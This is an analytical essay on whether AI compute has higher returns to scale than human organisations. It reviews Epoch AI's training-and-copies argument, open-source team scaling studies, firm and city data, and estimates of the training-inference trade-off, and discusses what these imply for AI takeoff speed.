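# Returns to scale in AI and in human organisations, and what they imply for takeoff speed

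## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

Returns to scale describe how a system's output changes as the system grows. If a bakery doubles its ovens and bakers and sells twice as much bread, it has constant returns. If it sells more than twice as much, its returns are increasing, and if it sells less than twice as much, they are diminishing. The concept also applies to an AI system, whose size is the number of chips it runs on, and to the companies and laboratories whose work AI might take over, whose size is the number of people on their staff. Some writers on AI expect increasing returns from adding chips and lower returns from adding people, and they conclude that AI will advance quickly from roughly human level to something far stronger.

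*Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* (2017), from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, addresses the simplest form of the question. If an artificial general intelligence, meaning software with roughly the range of a human mind, ran on more hardware with about the same algorithms, how would its measurable performance change?

Suppose the work an AI system does grows superlinearly, that is, more than in proportion to its hardware. Once hardware costing as much as one human worker can run a system that matches that worker, twice the hardware will run a system that does more than twice the work. A system that costs as much as two workers will therefore outperform them, and its owner can get there by buying more chips, without any new invention. AI Impacts extended this reasoning to an entity 64 times as costly as a human and "almost incomparably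 better at thinking".

Conversely, if big installations get more out of each dollar than small ones, the first system to match humans dollar for dollar may be a huge one. It might do a thousand people's work for what a thousand people cost, while hardware costing as much as one person still does much less than one person's work. Or human-like software might first appear on hardware far cheaper than a human, and its owners could then scale it up at once. AI Impacts gave this as one reason some people expect fast progress from below human level to above it, but did not endorse the premise. It concluded that nobody knew the answer to its question, and listed places to look for evidence (existing software, brain size among humans and between species) that it had not yet investigated.

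### Three claims that often travel together

The argument tacitly assumes that two humans do exactly twice the work of one. If two people working together do more or less than that, the comparison changes even though the machine is the same. So it helps to separate three claims that are often presented as one.

1. The output of an AI installation grows more than in proportion to its chips.
2. The output of an AI installation grows faster with size than the output of a human organisation does.
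3. Takeoff, the rise of AI from human level to far beyond it, will therefore outrun forecasts that continue past trends.

To test them one needs a number for "more than in proportion". The scale exponent is the power *p* in the formula

output = *k* × size^*p*,

where *k* is a constant. Above 1 the returns are increasing (superlinear), below 1 they are diminishing (sublinear). The quickest way to read an exponent is to double the size, which multiplies output by 2^*p*.

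| Scale exponent | Output at twice the size | Output at ten times the size | Output per chip or per worker after one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 3.2 times | 29% lower |
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times | unchanged |
| 1.3 | 2.46 times | 20 times | 23% higher |

The exponent can also be calculated from measured results. If doubling the number of workers multiplies output by 1.8, the exponent over that range is the base-2 logarithm of 1.8, about 0.85. The exponent may be different over another range, because real systems need not have the same exponent at every size. It also depends on how output is measured, since a gain that looks small in test points can be large in discoveries made.

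In this section, *a* is the exponent relating an AI installation's output to its number of chips, and *b* is the exponent relating a human organisation's output to its number of staff. AI has increasing returns to chips if *a* is above 1. It has a scaling advantage over human organisations if *a* is above *b*, whether or not *a* is above 1. If *a* is 1.3 and *b* is 1.4, doubling both chips and staff multiplies AI output by 2.46 and human output by 2.64, so AI falls behind despite its increasing returns. If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.6, both have diminishing returns (a doubling multiplies output by 1.74 and 1.52 respectively), but after ten doublings the ratio of AI output to human output has quadrupled. The value of *b* has to be measured in real organisations and can't be assumed to be 1 or less.

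The inference from increasing returns to takeoff is weaker still. In November 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. If it keeps that pace and the exponent *a* is 1.3, output grows about 3.5 times a year. A forecast that assumed output grows only as fast as computing capacity would be too low, but extrapolating past output would already predict this growth. Output would grow faster than that trend only if computing capacity started to grow faster, the exponent rose, or AI's own work began to speed up the development of better AI.

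People who expect trends to bend upwards mostly appeal to changes of this kind. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei argued that extrapolation probably underestimates the coming rate of progress, because AI now writes much of the code at Anthropic, the AI company he heads, and so helps to build its own successors. This feedback could operate even if *a* were below 1.

### Takeoff speed, trends and the price of computing

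"Takeoff speed" has several meanings. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) sets out two of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, classed takeoffs by duration: a slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined takeoff speed by the growth of the world economy. In his definition, a takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling within some four-year interval before the first one-year doubling begins. A slow takeoff in this sense can still end with an economy that doubles every year.

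A third usage defines takeoff speed by AI abilities. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, measures the time from an "automated coder", which could replace a project's whole coding staff, to superintelligence, which would be much better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. One of the group's forecasters counted anything under a year as fast. A ten-month takeoff would therefore be fast by that forecaster's standard and moderate by Bostrom's, and Christiano's test couldn't be applied without figures for world output.

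A trend forecast extends the past rate of progress without modelling its causes. The usual example comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. METR tracked the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time a human would need, and extended the curve. The AI Futures Project starts from that curve and models factors that could bend it, none of which is a scale exponent. Growth in chips, staff and data might slow, which would bend the curve downwards. Automated research might bend it upwards, and so might a tendency for each doubling of task length to come more easily than the last.

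Hardware price-performance is the compute a buyer gets per dollar of hardware. It can improve even as chip prices rise. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), Nvidia's leading chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but the later chip did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that price-performance improved by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 across the chips that buyers actually bought, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. Most of that improvement came at once, when Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over the market. If the exponent *a* were 1.3, a buyer with a fixed budget would turn 49% more compute into about 68% more output, so better hardware could be worth more than a count of replaced workers suggests.

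In the argument from 2017, "human-level" means equal performance at equal cost, but AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) uses "human-level hardware" for machines that perform as many computations per second as a brain and cost no more to run. Such machines could exist for years before anyone had software to make them think. If they existed in quantity, the result would be a hardware overhang, which AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines as a state in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists by the time the software arrives. There would probably be many such systems soon after the first. If the software came first, while running it was still expensive, powerful AI would stay rare for a while.

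Not everyone uses "overhang" this way. *Taboo compute overhang*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the writer's friends gave different answers when asked what the term meant. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The writer thought this concept useless, because how much hardware is enough depends on how good the algorithms are. That objection doesn't apply to the AI Impacts definition, which refers to the moment when the software exists. With an overhang in that sense, the scale exponent matters immediately, because the owners can run the new software at large scale from the start.

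### What the chips do: training, copies and agents

Compute is the amount of calculation a job uses, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The word also covers the stock of chips that supplies the calculation. AI developers use training compute (*T*) to make a model and inference compute (*I*) to run it. They commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, while one running instance needs a few dozen, according to a March 2025 analysis by Epoch AI. Once the model is trained, they can run as many instances as their chips allow.

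A copy is one running instance of a model. An agent is a copy that uses tools over many steps, for example to edit files and run programs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes substantial progress on agents that carry out longer tasks with less human oversight. It also reports that many developers now scale up inference-time compute, the computation a model does while working on a problem. Extra inference compute can therefore be used to run more copies or to let each copy do more reasoning.

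An owner with twice the chips can do more than run twice the copies, so the two cases need separate exponents. The parallel exponent, *s*, covers adding copies of an unchanged model. The total AI exponent, *a*, covers everything an owner can do with more chips, including training a better model. Epoch AI's case for increasing returns depends on the difference between the two exponents. On that argument, running twice as many copies doubles output. If the owner also uses the larger stock of chips to double training compute, each copy should turn inference compute into output more efficiently, so total output more than doubles. The size of the extra gain depends on the training-inference trade-off, *c*, which is the number of orders of magnitude of inference compute that a developer saves, at equal output, by using ten times as much training compute. Epoch AI's earlier work suggested a value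 around 1, with substantial uncertainty.

In this argument, *s* equals 1 by assumption. Epoch AI built a simple growth model on top of the argument and listed linear scaling with the number of AI workers among the model's unrealistic features.

Counts of "digital workers" rest on the same assumption. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) estimated that OpenAI's model GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and divided that by the number of tokens equivalent to a human working day. It estimated the divisor in two ways, from human thinking speed and from the tokens GPT-5 used on METR's software tasks. The combined estimate was about 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million, and applied only to tasks that the AI could do. Dividing OpenAI's compute by that of a human brain would have given around 100,000 workers.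 Even an exact count would not show how much 7 million copies could achieve on one hard problem.

A headcount also misses quality. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) counts AI research effort in human equivalents, and its baseline treats better training only as a way to run more AIs on the same compute. But it adds that the same number of smarter AIs will often be far more capable together than twice as many AIs at the original level. Chips are an imperfect measure of capacity too. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year when raw compute grew 2.6 times, so an exponent measured against raw compute will not match one measured against the capacity to run agents.

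### Independent jobs and joint tasks

Whether *s* is near 1 depends on the work. Independent jobs, such as translating a thousand contracts or answering a thousand customers, need no communication between workers, so two copies can finish about twice as many in a day as one. A joint task is a single problem that many workers must solve together, such as designing a processor. Amodei's description of powerful AI includes both kinds of work, with millions of copies that can act independently on unrelated tasks or collaborate as humans would.

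Some steps in a joint task have to wait for others. If a project would take one agent 100 hours, 20 of them on steps that must be done in sequence, two agents who split the rest perfectly finish in 60 hours, which is 1.67 times as fast. Ten agents finish in 28 hours, and no number of agents can finish in under 20. Coordination cost, which is the time, tokens and errors involved in dividing the work, communicating and merging the results, reduces the gain further. But a group whose members specialise may solve a problem that none of them could solve alone. If output means problems solved, going from one worker to several then raises output from zero to one.

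Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI takeoff, argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that people scale badly. His example was the 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov, then world champion, and a World Team of more than fifty thousand people playing over the internet. About five thousand people voted on a typical move, and four young chess stars coordinated them. The team played far better than its best individual members but still lost after 62 moves. Yudkowsky thought it lost because its members could exchange only words, whereas AIs could have copied chess skill from one to another. The game is weak evidence, as he acknowledged in a later footnote, because Kasparov had been reading the team's forum as it deliberated.

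Much of the disagreement about scale comes from people having different kinds of work in mind. On independent jobs, two people do about twice the work of one person, and two copies of an AI do about twice the work of one copy, so copying alone doesn't give AI a better exponent. Any advantage AI has on these jobs must come from better training, which is Epoch AI's argument. Yudkowsky's argument is about joint tasks, where *s* and *b* may both be well below 1 and the side that coordinates with less effort has the advantage.

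Even on joint tasks, poor human scaling supports Yudkowsky's case only if humans themselves are the cause. He thought that science gains remarkably little from extra scientists, and he considered two charitable explanations, that problems get harder as fields grow or that discoveries must build on one another in sequence. If either is right, he conceded, AIs spreading onto new hardware would not scale much faster than human scientists do. He favoured a less charitable explanation, that the bureaucracy and habits of human science waste most of the added effort.

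## How the output of human organisations changes with size

Yudkowsky complains that science gains little from extra scientists. Economists, psychologists and software engineers had already been asking the broader question of how much more a group gets done when it adds people, and their answers supply the human exponent *b*. A mistake about *b* undermines the case for an AI scaling advantage as much as a mistake about AI does.

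### Why size helps and why it hurts

Adam Smith described a pin factory in which ten workers, each doing one or two steps of the job, made about 48,000 pins a day. He doubted that one of them working alone could have made twenty. Division of labour lets people become quick at a narrow job and saves the time they would spend switching between tasks. Larger groups can also spread fixed costs, such as the cost of writing a program, which is the same whether ten people use it or ten million. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, gives this as a reason why digital technology may favour larger firms. A larger group is also more likely to include someone who has already solved a given problem.

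The time people spend communicating reduces these gains. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk, so 5 people form 10 pairs and 50 people form 1,225. If each person must spend 1% of the working week communicating with each colleague, total output is proportional to *n* × (1 − 0.01(*n* − 1)). Output then peaks at about 50 people and falls to zero at 101, when communication takes up the whole week.

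Frederick Brooks, who had managed the writing of IBM's OS/360 operating system, used this count of channels in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Brooks's law holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later, partly because experienced staff must stop work to teach the newcomers. The law concerns adding people partway through a project, so it can be true even where a team that was larger from the start would have finished sooner.

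No real organisation of 101 people lets everyone talk to everyone. If 100 of them report to one manager, they need 100 communication channels instead of 5,050. But one person can supervise only so many others, so a growing firm adds layers of managers. The economist Oliver Williamson argued in 1967 that a firm loses some control at each layer, because subordinates misunderstand instructions or follow aims of their own. These losses compound. If each manager directs ten people, and 90% of the effort at each layer serves the purpose of the layer above, a firm with five layers below the top gets only 59% of the useful work that its 100,000 front-line workers could do. The implied scale exponent is 1 + ln 0.9/ln 10, or about 0.95. Output per head therefore falls by only about 3% each time the firm doubles in size, though over many doublings this can make a huge firm look very wasteful beside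 a small one.

In 1937 Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when people could buy every service from one another on a market, and why, if firms are so useful, one giant firm does not employ everyone. He answered that hiring people saves the cost of finding suppliers and bargaining with them, but managers direct each additional activity less well. A firm therefore expands until organising one more activity internally costs as much as buying it on the market.

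In *Organizing Intelligence*, a theoretical model of firms that employ people and AI, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) attribute the human limits to people's finite attention and memory, the knowledge lost when people summarise it for someone else, and private career interests that conflict with the firm's. Some of these limits might not apply to copies of one AI model, but we first need to know how much they reduce the output of human organisations.

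### Software teams

The richest data come from open-source software, which anyone may read and improve, because its public records show who changed what and when. Two teams at ETH Zurich used these records and reached opposite conclusions.

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?*, split the history of 164 software projects into five-day windows and compared the number of commits (recorded batches of changes) with the number of active developers in each. Commits rose with the number of developers raised to a power that averaged about 4/3, so windows with twice as many developers had about 2.5 times as many commits. The exponent for the Apache web server was 1.5. This more-than-proportional increase faded in projects with more than 30 or 40 developers.

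They offered two explanations. One is that commits trigger further commits, as when a new feature brings in people to fix its bugs. The other is that a few developers contribute far more than the rest, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. If the share of developers making more than *r* commits falls as 1/*r*^μ, with μ below 1, a group's typical total grows as its size to the power 1/μ. In this second explanation, developers don't make each other more productive. It also seems too weak to explain the Apache result on its own, because the measured μ of 0.92 gives an exponent of only 1.09.

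Release schedules could also explain this pattern. If more developers are active in the week before a release and each of them does more, commits per head would rise with the number of active developers even if working alongside others did not affect anyone's productivity.

Ingo Scholtes, Pavlin Mavrodiev and Frank Schweitzer (2016) studied 58 popular software projects, counting as a team member everyone who had committed code in the previous 295 days. They measured weekly output by the number of characters changed. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2016) summarises their result as output per member scaling with team size to the power −0.86. Total output therefore scaled with team size to the power 0.14, so doubling the team added about 10%. The definition of a team member makes large projects look less productive, because a volunteer who fixes one typo and leaves still counts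 for 295 days. But returns still diminished when one-time contributors were excluded.

Maillart and Sornette replied that Scholtes's sample contained only large projects, whereas their own result held for up to 30 to 50 people working at once. On that account, small teams gain from size and large ones lose. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) tested this explanation by applying each team's method to the other team's projects, and found that the choice of method mattered more than the choice of projects. Sornette's method gave increasing returns in 55 of Scholtes's 58 projects, and Scholtes's method gave diminishing returns in 130 of Sornette's 159.

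Both methods were biased. Sornette's team averaged the slope over only those periods in which it differed clearly from zero, which excluded low slopes and raised the average. Scholtes's team included each project's launch, when one or two developers may upload a lot of code written earlier, making small teams look more productive than they are. When Gut and Goldman reran each team's method on that team's own projects, the shares of projects with increasing returns differed by 99 percentage points. When they corrected both methods and applied them to all the projects, the difference was still 49 points.

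*Big Data = Big Insights?*, by Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues including Scholtes (2022), used a better sample. Most projects on GitHub are tiny, so they sampled from ten bands of team size, which gave them 201 projects with between 2 and 1,711 developers. They measured output in eight ways, from commits to the complexity of the code. Output per developer fell as team size rose, with an exponent between −0.20 and −0.34, so the exponent for total output is between 0.66 and 0.80. Team size explained at most 11% of the variation in output per developer in these fits, so it is a poor predictor of a team's productivity. Developers also got less done in teams where they more often edited other people's code, as one would expect if coordination problems cause the decline.

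A replication, *Oops!... I did it again* (2025), extracted data from ten of these projects with four different tools. With every tool, output per head fell as teams grew. The exponent for total output was between 0.46 and 0.54 for commits and between 0.05 and 0.10 for functions changed. For an index of the effort needed to write the code, it was below zero, meaning that larger teams got less done in total by that measure. The original data for the same ten projects give 0.48 for functions changed and 0.65 for the effort index. How fast output per head falls therefore depends heavily on what one counts and how.

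Very small teams may be an exception. Gut and Goldman cite work by Murić and colleagues, who found that projects with fewer than 20 contributors had increasing returns, which weakened beyond ten people. In the most productive of these teams, a few developers did most of the work and the rest contributed occasionally. Brooks had recommended a similar arrangement, a "surgical team" in which a few specialists write most of the code and everyone else supports them.

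It is also unclear whether commercial teams behave like volunteers. Lavazza and colleagues mostly found no statistically reliable economies or diseconomies of scale in industrial data that Gut and Goldman also review. None of these studies assigned developers to teams at random, so none of the exponents measures what happens when a manager doubles a team.

### Firms and cities

Economists usually measure a firm's returns to scale by how much its output grows when all its inputs (staff, machines, buildings, materials) grow in the same proportion. The Bundesbank (2025) reported that, among more than two million firms in five European countries, most have constant returns and a smaller but notable share have increasing returns. The average exponent across sectors is 0.98, where 1 means constant returns, and sectors range from 0.74 to 1.18.

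An exponent for staff alone is harder to estimate. *Relations between allometric scalings and fluctuations in complex systems* (2012) found that Japanese firms' sales follow a power law in the number of employees. But sales include the value of what a firm buys from its suppliers, so a firm that outsources more of its production will have higher sales per employee even if its staff are no more productive.

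Comparing large firms with small ones also mixes the effect of size with differences in technology. In *Scalable versus Productive Technologies*, Hubmer, Chan and colleagues used data from thirteen countries and found higher returns to scale in larger firms, mainly because those firms' output responds more to bought-in materials and services. Productivity also rose with size, but declined in the largest tenth of firms. They attribute most of the difference in returns to lasting differences between firms' technologies. Firms with scalable technology tend to become large, and a small firm would not acquire their exponent by hiring. If, as Coase's reasoning suggests, firms stop growing when further growth is no longer profitable, the sizes we observe are the ones that worked, and a firm forced to double might do much worse than 0.98.

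In cities, by contrast, output grows faster than population. Luís Bettencourt and colleagues (2007) found that wages, patents and economic output in US metropolitan areas grow as population to the power of about 1.15, a result that Sornette and colleagues compare with their own. Output per person is therefore about 11% higher with each doubling of population. The usual explanation is that people in large cities meet and learn from more people. Part of the gain may come instead from able people moving to large cities, in which case a person would gain less than 11% by moving to a city twice the size. Crime grows with a similar exponent, so contact between people doesn't only increase useful work.

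Sornette and colleagues tried to derive the city exponent from their exponent of 4/3 for software projects. They treated a city as a collection of separate groups, each with that same exponent, and assumed that group sizes follow a power law with exponent *z*. The city's exponent is then (4/3)/*z*, so a *z* of 1.16 gives 1.15. But the value they cite for US firms is nearer 1.25, which gives a city exponent of only 1.07. The city's increasing returns in this derivation also come from the largest groups, whereas in their data the effect faded in large projects.

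*Scaling laws and a general theory for the growth of public companies* (Zhang, 2021) examined 31,553 US companies over nearly 70 years and found that they grow as a power of time, whereas cities often grow exponentially. A city can grow by adding new firms, even if its existing firms don't scale well.

### Research, and growth through ideas

In the growth models of the economist Charles Jones, the number of new ideas produced in a year is

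new ideas = δ × *R*^λ × *A*^φ,

where *R* is the number of researchers, *A* is the stock of existing ideas and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is the "stepping on toes" parameter. If λ is below 1, doubling the researchers less than doubles the year's ideas, because some of them duplicate one another's work or race for the same discovery. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. It is negative if ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

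Yudkowsky's explanations for the poor scaling of science involve different parameters of this formula. If problems get harder as a field advances, φ is lower, and this would slow AI researchers too. Wasted parallel effort lowers λ, and better-coordinated researchers might avoid some of it.

Long-run growth data can't be used to estimate λ and φ separately. When research effort grows steadily for long enough, the stock of ideas grows as *R* to the power λ/(1 − φ), so the data only determine this ratio. A λ of 0.75 with a φ of −2 gives 0.25, and so does a λ of 0.5 with a φ of −1. Other studies estimate λ more directly by relating patents to research spending. Samuel Kortum reported in 1993 that these estimates ranged from 0.1 to 0.6, which means that doubling spending raises patents by 7% to 52%. But patents are a poor measure of ideas, because one patent may be worth thousands of others and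 many discoveries are never patented.

The same formula shows how an economy can have increasing returns while its laboratories and firms do not. Every firm can use the same idea at once, but not the same machine. If the ratio is 0.25 and output per worker is proportional to the stock of ideas, an economy with twice as many people, and so twice as many researchers, eventually has 19% more ideas. Twice the workers, each 19% more productive, produce 2.38 times as much, which is an exponent of 1.25. The gain takes decades to arrive, and the firms that pay for the research capture only part of it.

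Even without new ideas, an economy can overcome the limits of individual firms by adding more firms. In an example from Imas and colleagues, twelve programmers produce 57.2 units in one firm, but 59.5 in total when split into two firms of six. People can set up a second copy of an arrangement that works at one size, provided the work can be divided and there are customers for twice as much output.

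### Choosing the human baseline

There is no single value of *b*, because it depends on what grows, what counts as output and how long one waits.

| Study | What grows | What counts as output | Exponent | Output after one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sornette and colleagues | Developers active in the same five days | Commits | 1.33 | 2.5 times |
| Scholtes and colleagues | Everyone who contributed in 295 days | Characters changed | 0.14 | 1.1 times |
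| Gote and colleagues | Everyone who contributed in 42 weeks | Eight measures of code | 0.66 to 0.80 | 1.6 to 1.7 times |
| Bundesbank | All inputs of a firm | The firm's output | 0.98 on average | 1.97 times |
| Bettencourt and colleagues | Population of a city | Wages, patents, economic output | 1.15 | 2.2 times |
| Kortum | Research spending | Patents | 0.1 to 0.6 | 1.07 to 1.5 times |

The choice of human exponent can determine whether AI output grows faster or slower than human output. Suppose copies of a model have a parallel exponent *s* of 0.9. If the human exponent is 0.7, which is typical of the open-source teams that Gote's group studied, AI output quadruples relative to human output over ten doublings in size. If people instead form new firms whenever the old ones get too big, the human exponent is 1, and AI output halves relative to human output over the same range.

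An owner who doubles the number of chips can run one enormous team of agents or a thousand small ones. In a fair comparison, people can also choose between one large organisation and many small ones, so for independent jobs the human baseline is about 1, meaning that doubling the number of people roughly doubles output. A badly run large firm is the wrong baseline because its customers can go to two better-run small ones.

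A joint task, such as designing a processor, is not finished sooner when a second firm does the same work separately. On such tasks, an exponent below 1 is a real limit on human organisations, and AI could gain an advantage by coordinating better. AI should still be compared with the best way people have found to organise the task at that size, such as a small core of specialists with others in support.

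The inputs on each side of the comparison must also match. Because *s* holds the model fixed, it should be compared with adding people of the same skill, with equipment to match. Because *a* includes better training, it should be compared with what people achieve with twice the budget, some of which can pay for better recruits, education and research. Over a few years, the human side might be a well-run firm or laboratory, and over decades it is an economy, whose exponent may well be above 1. Comparing *a* with the output of volunteers on GitHub would include investment in ability for the AI but only added people for the humans.

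## What extra computing power buys: better models and more copies

In March 2025, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI argued that the total AI exponent *a* is above 1 because the gains from running more copies and from training a better model multiply together. Their argument needs only two assumptions.

### Train once, run many copies

Let *f*(*T*, *I*) be the output of an AI system whose model was trained with compute *T* and which runs on inference compute *I*. Output could be lines of code of a certain quality, or contracts translated. Epoch AI assumes the following.

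1. With the model fixed, twice the inference compute produces twice the output. Then *f*(*T*, *I*) = *g*(*T*) × *I*, where *g*(*T*) is the output per unit of inference compute from a model with training *T*.
2. The training-inference trade-off *c* is constant. A developer who divides training compute by *x* can keep output the same by multiplying inference compute by *x*^*c*. Then *f*(*T*, *I*) = *f*(*T*/*x*, *I* × *x*^*c*).

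The second equation holds for every *x*, so we can set *x* equal to *T*:

*f*(*T*, *I*) = *f*(1, *I* × *T*^*c*).

Under the first assumption, the right-hand side equals *g*(1) × *I* × *T*^*c*. Since *g*(1) is a constant, output is proportional to *I* × *T*^*c*. Doubling both kinds of compute therefore multiplies output by 2 × 2^*c*, or 2^(1+*c*). With Epoch AI's rough value of *c* = 1, output quadruples, and the total exponent *a* is 2.

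In Epoch AI's example, a developer starts with 10^26 FLOP of training compute and 10^26 FLOP of inference compute. Doubling inference compute lets the developer run twice as many copies, which doubles output. Doubling training compute instead also doubles output, because each unit of inference compute then produces twice as much. Doing both doubles total compute and quadruples output.

The new model only has to do the same work with less inference compute, for instance because it is smaller and was trained on more data, or because it makes fewer false starts. It does not have to be twice as clever. Extra copies can start work at once, while the gain from training comes only when the new model is finished.

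A company has to train each worker separately. Suppose training works on people as it does on models, so that *N* workers who each received training costing *t* produce *N* × *t*^*c*. If the company doubles both its headcount and its total training budget, it has 2*N* workers with the same training as before, and output doubles. To double each worker's training too, it would have to spend four times its original training budget. An AI developer only has to double its training compute, because all the copies share the result.

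People share some of what makes them productive. One author can write a textbook that a million students use, and Epoch AI accepts that research gives human economies increasing returns in a similar way. But each student still has to spend years learning from the textbook.

### Where the trade-off gives out

Developers can't substitute inference for training indefinitely. A barely trained network won't write a working program however long it runs, and the known techniques work over only a few factors of ten of compute.

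Epoch AI's answer is that the trade-off need only hold while the ratio *T*/*I* stays between two fixed limits. Take *c* = 1 and suppose it holds for ratios from 1 to 4. A developer starts with *T* = 2 and *I* = 0.5, in some unit, so the ratio is 4. It first runs four times as many copies, which raises *I* to 2, lowers the ratio to 1 and quadruples output. It then doubles training to 4 and halves inference to 1, which leaves output unchanged and brings the ratio back to 4. Both kinds of compute have doubled, output has quadrupled, and the developer can go round again. With limits *k*₁ and *k*₂, each round multiplies both by (*k*₂/*k*₁)^(1/(1+*c*)). (Epoch AI's post prints the exponent as 1 + *c*, which would overshoot the limits, but the conclusion is unaffected.)

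Increasing returns to computing power can't continue indefinitely, because every unit of output needs some minimum amount of computation. An original token needs at least about 1 FLOP. If *N* chips produced tokens in proportion to *N*^*a*, with *a* above 1, the computation per token would fall below that minimum once *N* was large enough.

The floor of 1 FLOP per token is far off. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023) uses the rule that a language model needs about two FLOP per token for each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A model with 100 billion parameters then needs about 200 billion FLOP per token. If each doubling of training compute halves that figure, the model reaches 1 FLOP per token after about 37 doublings. Further training stops improving performance on a given task before then, so Epoch AI claims increasing returns only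 for some number of doublings, which varies by task.

### When copies don't add up

The first assumption is doubtful for joint tasks. Epoch AI doesn't treat that case, so the extension that follows is worked out here.

Replace the first assumption with *f*(*T*, *I*) = *g*(*T*) × *I*^*s*, where *s* is the parallel exponent, and keep the second. Setting *x* equal to *T* again gives *f*(1, *I* × *T*^*c*), which now equals *g*(1) × (*I* × *T*^*c*)^*s*. Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies output by 2^(*s*(1+*c*)), so

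*a* = *s*(1 + *c*).

Returns are increasing only if *s* is above 1/(1 + *c*), which is 0.5 when *c* is 1.

| Parallel exponent *s* | *a* if *c* = 0.5 | *a* if *c* = 1 | *a* if *c* = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.35 | 1.8 | 2.16 |
| 0.7 | 1.05 | 1.4 | 1.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.72 |

The installation as a whole can therefore have increasing returns even if its copies cooperate quite badly. When *s* is 0.7, doubling the number of copies raises output by only 62%, but doubling the training compute as well brings the gain to 164% if *c* is 1. When *s* is 0.3, which is a very poor return on extra copies, no value of *c* in the table is high enough to give increasing returns.

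The formula treats *s* and *c* as separate constants, but better-trained models may also be better at dividing up work. In that case, *s* rises with training and the formula understates the gain. Later sections report what experiments with many agents found about *s*.

### How much inference compute does training save?

Epoch AI's value of about 1 for *c* comes from the 2023 report by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, which compared techniques for shifting compute between training and inference. They expected that for most language tasks a developer could cut training compute by a factor of ten by using 10 to 100 times more inference compute, which puts *c* between 1 and 2. They also expected that a developer could cut inference compute by a factor of ten by using 10 to 100 times more training compute, which puts *c* between 0.5 and 1. The second range is the relevant one for increasing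 returns, because there the developer is adding training compute.

The value of *c* also differs between techniques. Training a smaller model on more data reduced inference compute by 0.7 factors of ten and increased training compute by 1.2, so *c* was about 0.6. Pruning, which removes the least important parameters and retrains the rest, gave a *c* of about 1.4 at the largest scale tested, although the data came from image models. For programs that play the board game Hex by searching through possible moves, *c* was about 1.6 for weak programs and 0.7 for strong ones, and the trade-off disappeared as play became perfect.

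These figures predate reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. The most direct recent evidence is from *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026). It groups models by training compute and compares how many tokens the best in each group needed to reach a given score. To get 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while models with a tenth of that training compute needed 1.6 million. The post gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the two counts differ by a factor of 14, which is 1.16 orders of magnitude.

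A model with ten times the training compute is also usually bigger, so it uses more FLOP per token. If developers enlarge the model and its training data in equal proportion, ten times the training compute means about 3.2 times the FLOP per token, and *c* falls to about 0.7. The increase can be smaller: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b but uses only 1.4 times as many parameters for each token, and at that ratio *c* would be about 1. The groups in this comparison also contain models of different ages from different companies, so some of the apparent saving may come from better methods in the models that happened to get more compute.

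Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes, may have a lower *c*. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that ten times more inference often helps as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training (the initial training on text), which puts *c* between 1 and 2. For reinforcement learning, Ord later used a chart that OpenAI published with its o1 model. On a mathematics exam, 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At those rates, matching 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, which gives a *c* of 0.5.

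Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepted much of Ord's analysis but gave little weight to the 10,000 figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the chart's compute axis, the chart has few data points, and a better training algorithm more than doubled the slope in a smaller-scale study.

Ord's other point is harder to dismiss. Reinforcement learning helps largely because it teaches models to make good use of longer outputs, so the developer must also pay for more inference to get the benefit. This conflicts with the derivation's second assumption, that training compute replaces inference compute.

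| Evidence | What it compares | Implied *c* |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 | Smaller language models with more training data | 0.6 |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | Pruned image models | 1.4 |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | Search in Hex, strong and weak players | 0.7 to 1.6 |
| Forethought | Pre-training against inference | 1 to 2 |
| Ord's reading of the o1 chart | Reinforcement learning against inference | 0.5 |
| Ruiloba Portilla | Reasoning models on science questions, converted to FLOP | 0.7 to 1 |

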